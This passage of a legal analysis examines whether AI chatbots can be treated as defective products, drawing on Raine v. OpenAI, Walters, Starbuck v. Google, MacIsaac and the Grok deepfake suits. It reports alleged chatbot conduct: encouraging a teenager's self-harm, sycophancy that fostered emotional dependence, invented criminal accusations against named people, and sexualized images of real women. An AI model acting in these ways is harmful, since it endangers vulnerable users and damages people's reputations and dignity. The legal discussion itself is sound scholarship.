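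Assessing ChatGPT feature by feature therefore seems better than classifying it as a whole, and it resembles Conway's approach in *Garcia*. It is far from certain that other courts will agree. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, since they have typically treated software as a service.

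### The two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. A product fails the consumer expectations test if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the risk-benefit test if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In weighing them, the jury considers whether a safer alternative design was available and feasible, and what it would have cost.

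In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the consumer expectations test for cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Technical questions go to the risk-benefit test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs using that test only have to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless. In a close case, the same evidence could therefore lead to a different result depending on whether the court treats the chatbot as a product.

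Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they describe GPT-4o as a product "and/or product-like software" and allege that it fails both tests.

On consumer expectations, the plaintiffs say nobody would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then encourage him to harm himself and tell him how, or expect its safety features to weaken during normal use. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A jury can judge the first expectation without an expert, but the second may be too technical for this test, because few people know how a safeguard should perform after several hundred messages.

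For the risk-benefit test, the Raines allege a combination of defects:

- conflicting instructions that kept the model from recognizing that a user was planning suicide
- no automatic end to conversations about self-harm, although ChatGPT flatly refused some requests involving copyrighted material
- features that encouraged emotional dependence in order to keep people using the product

The plaintiffs say OpenAI already had the safer design they propose. From July 2022, its guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of content, including self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. In conversations about mental health, the model was now supposed to encourage people to seek support and offer crisis resources, but it also "should not change or quit the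 conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

An earlier design is good evidence of feasibility, since OpenAI can hardly claim it couldn't build what it had already released. But the old rule may not have been as strict as the Raines claim. They say it barred any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce defines forbidden content as anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says he feels hopeless isn't necessarily asking for such content.

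A flat refusal is also not clearly safer. Someone who confides in a chatbot and gets only "I can't answer that" may be left with nobody to turn to. The Raines themselves cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that the chatbot instead say it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and direct the person to a crisis line or someone they trust. That is a more convincing alternative than the old rule because it gives up little that is useful and doesn't depend on the comparison with copyright, where a refusal puts nobody in danger.

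OpenAI can point out that the 2025 document also included a rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the allegations are true, ChatGPT broke that rule in its conversations with Adam. That would be a design problem rather than an isolated failure, because every copy of GPT-4o had the same instructions and, on the Raines' account, the same tendency to lose its safeguards in long conversations.

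Another difficulty is that nobody can fully explain why a language model produces a particular sentence. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival AI company Anthropic, on this opacity and suggests that such systems may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. This complicates a claim that OpenAI should have trained a less sycophantic model. It is less of a problem for most of the changes the Raines propose, because written instructions and automatic cut-offs are ordinary engineering choices. An expert can run the model with and without a safeguard and compare the results, much as a crash test can show that an airbag works without anyone predicting each fracture.

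In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines allege that OpenAI gave users and parents no adequate warning about emotional dependence or the limits of its safeguards, and that with a proper warning they would have monitored or prevented Adam's use. This claim depends on what OpenAI knew or could have known at the time. Judge Seeborg observed in *Lyons* that a company might know about a risk of self-harm without knowing about a risk to other people.

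### Causation and misuse

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

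Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves. In California, a defect must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The Raines must still connect the alleged defects to Adam's death, and a jury could conclude that he would have died regardless of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI can use the 100 referrals to argue that its safeguards worked and that Adam ignored them. The Raines can reply that a system that detected a crisis 100 times should have done something other than continue the conversation. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations or alerted his parents. They also say ChatGPT often gave no warning. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI filed the complete transcripts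 under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side has quoted them more fairly.

OpenAI's other defence is misuse. To the extent that the death had any "cause", the company blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). OpenAI's terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing".

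The misuse argument is weak, at least as a complete defence. Under product law, manufacturers are expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had clearly foreseen this one, because its Model Spec contained instructions for talking to suicidal users. The causation argument is much stronger and will probably differ from case to case.

Causation is even harder to prove when the injured person never used the product. In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that a chatbot's developer isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. The plaintiff has to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to the attack and that the shooter's own decision does not relieve OpenAI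 of responsibility.

### Design claims and Section 230

Plaintiffs sue over design partly because of Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." Someone who sues Instagram over a harmful post will usually lose because another user wrote the post. Lawyers have avoided this problem by suing over things the company itself built, such as endless feeds or ineffective age checks. The families in *Neville* could not hold Snap liable for publishing a drug dealer's messages, but they could allege that its design put dealers in touch with children.

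ChatGPT's answers differ because OpenAI's own model generates them. The statute defines a content provider to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI could argue that users supply the prompts and that the training data came from other people. That argument might work when ChatGPT copies someone's web page, but it poorly describes a reply that the model generated for one teenager and that appears nowhere else.

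Even if Section 230 is a weak defence, lawyers still plead defective design rather than sue over the chatbot's words, because courts in a long line of cases have refused to treat words as products and Conway left the First Amendment dispute open. A claim about a missing age check avoids both obstacles more easily than a claim about what ChatGPT told Adam Raine. The proposed scripted crisis message falls between the two, because it is a safeguard that also dictates what the chatbot says.

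### What a product duty would require of developers

Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a law firm's article from January 2026, says that courts had adopted no general theory of duty or defect for chatbots and that the judge in *Raine* had not resolved either question. The Raines say a careful company would have given GPT-4o consistent safety instructions, tested it thoroughly before release, stopped conversations about suicide, and included age verification and parental controls.

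The Raines want testing that resembles real use. They infer from OpenAI's published safety results for GPT-5, a later model, that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the category covering instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI tested it in multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5 percent. These figures are among the strongest evidence in the complaint because they come from OpenAI and concern the sort of use the product was built for. OpenAI could still fairly ask whether such tests were available in May 2024.

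A developer that adds safeguards has to decide how confident the system must be before it acts. The software allegedly flagged 377 messages, but only 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. A low threshold would catch more people in danger, but it would also interrupt novelists, nurses and people who are grieving. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would affect many people. A jury applying the risk-benefit test would have to weigh those false alarms, as well as the loss of privacy if OpenAI alerted parents or the authorities. However, a developer could set a low threshold for showing a crisis message and a much higher one for contacting anyone.

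A duty to warn would require developers to tell users, and the parents of minors, about risks such as emotional dependence and safeguards that weaken over time. Monitoring would mean looking for such problems after release and correcting them. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, which the Raines call superficial because parents must find them and switch them on. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* also describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

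Developers may feel some of this pressure even if they win. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that a defendant with a good legal defence may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. In a suit over a chatbot, those records would show whether the company knew about a weakness and released the model anyway.

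### Legislation that would settle the product question

Legislation could settle much of the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. Plaintiffs suing under it would not need to persuade a judge that software is a product, but they would still have to prove a defect and causation. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

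The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, even when customers use it over the internet instead of installing it. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a software-based service would therefore not exempt it. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

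The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Ruth Calder, the bookkeeper who lost a job over an invented conviction, could not use it. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, so a European judge may have to decide whether a complaint about a chatbot's answer concerns the software or the information it gave.

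## How far the new suits follow Brown's framework

Brown wrote about damage to reputation, which the European directive does not cover and most of the American product suits do not involve. Megan Garcia, whose case has since settled, and Adam Raine's parents sued over the deaths of their children. Their lawyers share Brown's central idea that a court should examine what the developer built, tested and left out instead of what a speaker intended.

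| | Brown's framework | Suits such as *Garcia* and *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person | Someone the chatbot describes, often not a user | Usually the user |
| Harm | Damage to reputation | Death or psychological injury |
| Alleged defect | Training data, hallucination controls or testing that make defamatory output likely | Missing age checks, human mannerisms, sycophancy, weak safeguards in a crisis |
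| Role of fault | Design choices replace the speaker's state of mind, or help to prove negligence | Plaintiffs plead strict liability and negligence together |
| Obstacle avoided | Actual malice and defamation law's other fault rules | Section 230 and the cases that refuse to treat words as products |

The families did not sue for defamation, so they did not need a way around the actual malice requirement. They also had no trouble with the economic loss rule, because a death is a personal injury. Brown's framework is therefore easier to apply to the harm in most of these suits than to defamation, the harm she designed it for.

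The resemblance does not show that Brown influenced the new suits. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, Musser and colleagues quote her article's account of a design defect in a footnote to the New York University clinic's brief. But her article is not known to be cited in the *Garcia* order, the briefs or the main complaints. Those suits more likely drew on earlier litigation over social media, the speciality of one of Garcia's law firms.

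### The bookkeeper's case under the Garcia limit

Judge Conway allowed product claims over defects in the app but not over ideas or expressions within it. That limit is a problem for Ruth Calder, the bookkeeper with the invented embezzlement conviction, because a sentence accusing her of a crime looks like a clear example of such expression.

The developer's best argument is that all the harm came from the sentence's meaning. In *Brookes*, the Lyft app could distract a driver whatever it displayed, but the hiring manager rejected Calder because of what the chatbot said about her. An expert can't find the alleged defect without reading the chatbot's answers and deciding which are false. An article from the American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that *Garcia* depends on whether a chatbot's words caused harm. The objection is stronger against Calder because she can't point to a missing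 age check or reporting tool.

Under Brown's approach, the defect existed before the manager typed anything. An expert could ask the model about a thousand people with clean records and count the false convictions it reports, then repeat the test on a version that checks criminal accusations before showing them to the user. If the second version reports far fewer, the difference lies in the design, and the expert has shown this without objecting to any idea. *Winter*, the mushroom case, offers some support. The court contrasted the mushroom book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for. A chatbot sold as a research tool arguably fails in that way when it makes up a criminal record.

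Calder could add that Conway accepted a loose connection between design and words in *Garcia* itself. But the developer's reading of the limit is probably better. Bambauer also takes the limit to exclude the content of conversations, and the only purpose of a check on accusations is to change that content. The expert's test would help Calder more as evidence of negligence in a defamation suit.

### Walters and the problem of releasing a system that errs

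Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had no evidence of that kind when he sued OpenAI for defamation. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT generated a false claim that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented.

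OpenAI won in May 2025, two days before the *Garcia* ruling. According to Inforrm, a media-law blog, the Georgia court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved negligence or actual malice, and he had no recoverable damages.

Walters's main argument on negligence was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing that it makes things up. Judge Tracie Cason, quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, responded that Walters had not identified any case holding a publisher negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She said such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," because a developer could not operate a language model without being liable for its errors, however careful it was. Walters also offered no evidence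 of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading."

Walters would also have failed the test that Musser and colleagues had proposed to the court in a brief five months earlier, because he identified no better design. They took the test from Georgia's product cases, in which courts consider whether the alternative was "a marketable reality and technologically feasible" when the maker designed the product. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, a post about the brief, Wang and Musser present the test as a way to avoid both blanket liability and blanket immunity. The outcome fits the brief, but that does not show that Cason relied on it.

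Cason's order and the brief differ on the standard of comparison. She asked about the skill and experience that members of OpenAI's profession normally exercise. Goldman sees a problem with this because OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard and will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not. The clinic's test gives a plaintiff somewhat more room to argue. Under that test, industry custom is important evidence of what was feasible, but a plaintiff could also point to a safer design that one competitor was already selling.

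The negligence ruling is close in substance to Brown's suggestion that courts use product law to assess fault in a defamation case. Cason called OpenAI a publisher, but she mostly examined its engineering. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) reports that she considered how OpenAI had trained and refined ChatGPT to reduce hallucinations, and its warnings to users. An AEI analysis also attributes the result to reasonable care in design.

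The ruling is still weak support for Brown. It comes from one trial judge, who would have dismissed the case on other grounds and who found that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. The judge's remark about strict liability doesn't settle whether Brown's alternative claim could work, because Walters sued only for defamation. A product claim would also have required more than he offered, because a plaintiff under strict liability must prove a defect, and showing that a product sometimes fails is not enough.

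The clinic's brief also covers what happens after release, which Brown's main examples of defects do not address. Here Musser and colleagues borrow from agency law, under which an employer may be liable for supervising an employee badly. A developer can supervise a chatbot by updating its filters or cutting off users who abuse it. In 2023, after an Australian mayor threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had a bribery conviction, OpenAI began filtering out the claim. Like Volokh, the clinic argues that a company shows actual malice if it could block a false statement but does nothing after credible notice.

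### Notice and knowledge in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, accuses Google of roughly that. He says he complained publicly in December 2023 about falsehoods from Bard, the chatbot Google later merged into Gemini, and wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made in the following two months, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal conviction.

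Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), applies established defamation law. Both sides accepted for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. Google also assumed for now that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that.

Starbuck emphasized his letters to Google's legal department. The court had not seen them, but Adams thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements, that they reached the people responsible for policing the output, and that those people could have acted but did not. That possibility was enough because Delaware's standard at this stage is lower than the federal one Conway applied in *Garcia*. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because it was decided after the parties had gathered evidence. Walters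 also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

Starbuck's other argument is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this as a chatbot allegedly informing on its maker. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant fabrication. This is a good objection, because a chatbot produces statements about its own training the same way it produces any other sentence. The statement about bias and the user count may therefore be hallucinations themselves. Google's design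 records would be far better evidence.

The ruling complicates Brown's argument, as Kaminski reports it for Jotwell, that developers will almost never have the intent defamation law requires. *Starbuck* suggests that a plaintiff can at least get past a motion to dismiss by telling the company about the problem and waiting to see whether it responds. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what particular people at Google knew, and Adams acknowledged that there is little case law on how to do that when the alleged defamer is an AI system.

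Notice also works better against repeated falsehoods than new ones. Four of the 22 statements place Starbuck at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and the kind of filter Volokh proposes could have stopped the repetitions once Google knew about the first. It would not have stopped a new story, such as the claim that Starbuck shot a man in the leg. To prevent that, Google would need a more general safeguard, perhaps a check on every accusation of crime against a named person. Whether Google should have had one is a question about design.

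Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so in his complaint. Starbuck will probably have to explain it later, because without identifying a fix, he will find it hard to show that Google ignored a problem it could have solved.

### MacIsaac's claim of defective design

The suit closest to Brown's proposal is Canadian. Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above search results, falsely described the musician Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after people complained, and later apologized. MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court. He alleges defamation and also that Google is "liable for injuries and losses arising from the AI overview's defective design", according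 to Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely identified him* (2026).

His situation is much like Calder's. He can identify readers who believed the falsehood and a job he lost because of it. Unlike the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI, he complains that a bad design damaged his reputation.

But Canadian law differs on fault, the point that matters most to Brown. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), Canada's Supreme Court held that a defamation plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant intended harm or was careless. It is then up to the defendant to establish a defence. Product-defect claims in Ontario generally do require negligence, and MacIsaac's lawyers use the language of negligence when they say Google "knew, or ought to have known" that the summaries could be wrong. Brown uses product law to avoid difficult questions of fault, but MacIsaac's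 design claim raises a question of fault that his defamation claim does not. The design claim may still help him if Google persuades the court that it did not itself publish the automated text, or it may support his request for punitive damages. A ruling in his favour would therefore do little to show whether the same claim could succeed in the United States.

### Grok's sexualized images

The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, involve a harm that falls between bodily injury and damage to reputation. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. In *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi describes the suit that Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, filed in New York on 15 January 2026. St. Clair argues that xAI is strictly liable because Grok is a defective product. Under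 New York's test, she must show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, and a jury would weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. xAI moved to take the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, saying that X's user agreement did not allow her to sue in New York.

A woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in California eight days later. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that her claims include design and manufacturing defects, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation. Doe had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and Grok turned it into one of her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that she suffered severe distress, missed work and worried that her employer or colleagues would see the picture.

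Doe's theory of the defect resembles Brown's example of a model trained on bad data. She says that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive material from its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images if xAI had done so. The comparison with competitors is the sort of evidence the clinic wanted. The causal claim is doubtful, at least for Doe's own picture, because a model can learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary holiday photographs. A rule against undressing real people in uploaded pictures would have been a more direct safeguard. xAI restricted the image feature on 8 January, which suggests that tighter controls were feasible. However, American courts limit the use of later fixes to prove a defect.

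These cases also show an advantage of product law unrelated to actual malice. Defamation requires a statement that someone could take as fact, and Walters lost partly because Riehl could not reasonably have taken ChatGPT's output that way. Someone who watches a user ask Grok to undress a woman knows the resulting picture is fake, but it can still humiliate her, and a product claim does not require anyone to believe it. The type of injury is more likely to be a problem for her, because courts have traditionally been wary of awarding damages for distress without physical harm. xAI also has a better Section 230 argument than OpenAI has for ChatGPT's conversations, because users supplied the photographs and the instructions, although Grok made the altered images.

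The reported rulings do not address these questions. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a dispute in the summer of 2026 over whether to move Doe's case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. By then the case had four plaintiffs, and the judge had allowed them to keep using pseudonyms.

### Brown's prediction about settlements

In 2025 Brown told The New York Times that technology companies would try to settle any defamation claim where they might be vulnerable. "They don't want the risk," she said, as quoted in The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*. In August 2025 Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck, on undisclosed terms, after its AI had also linked him to the Capitol riot. *Walters* is consistent with her prediction because OpenAI had little to fear from a plaintiff who admitted he had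 suffered no damage. *Starbuck v. Google* fits less well because Google chose to fight, but the company may yet settle now that it has lost its motion to dismiss.

A better test is the suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. The company says Google's AI repeatedly and falsely reported that the state had sued it over deceptive sales practices, and that customers cancelled as a result. Because the business is relatively unknown, it may have to prove only negligence, and it can point to specific losses. Defamation law fits its case better than a separate product claim, because the economic loss rule normally bars product claims for lost sales. It could still use design evidence to prove negligence, as Brown's second proposal suggests. But if Brown is right about settlements, companies will settle strong cases like this one and judges will mostly rule on weak ones like *Walters*,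 so her proposal might never get a proper test.
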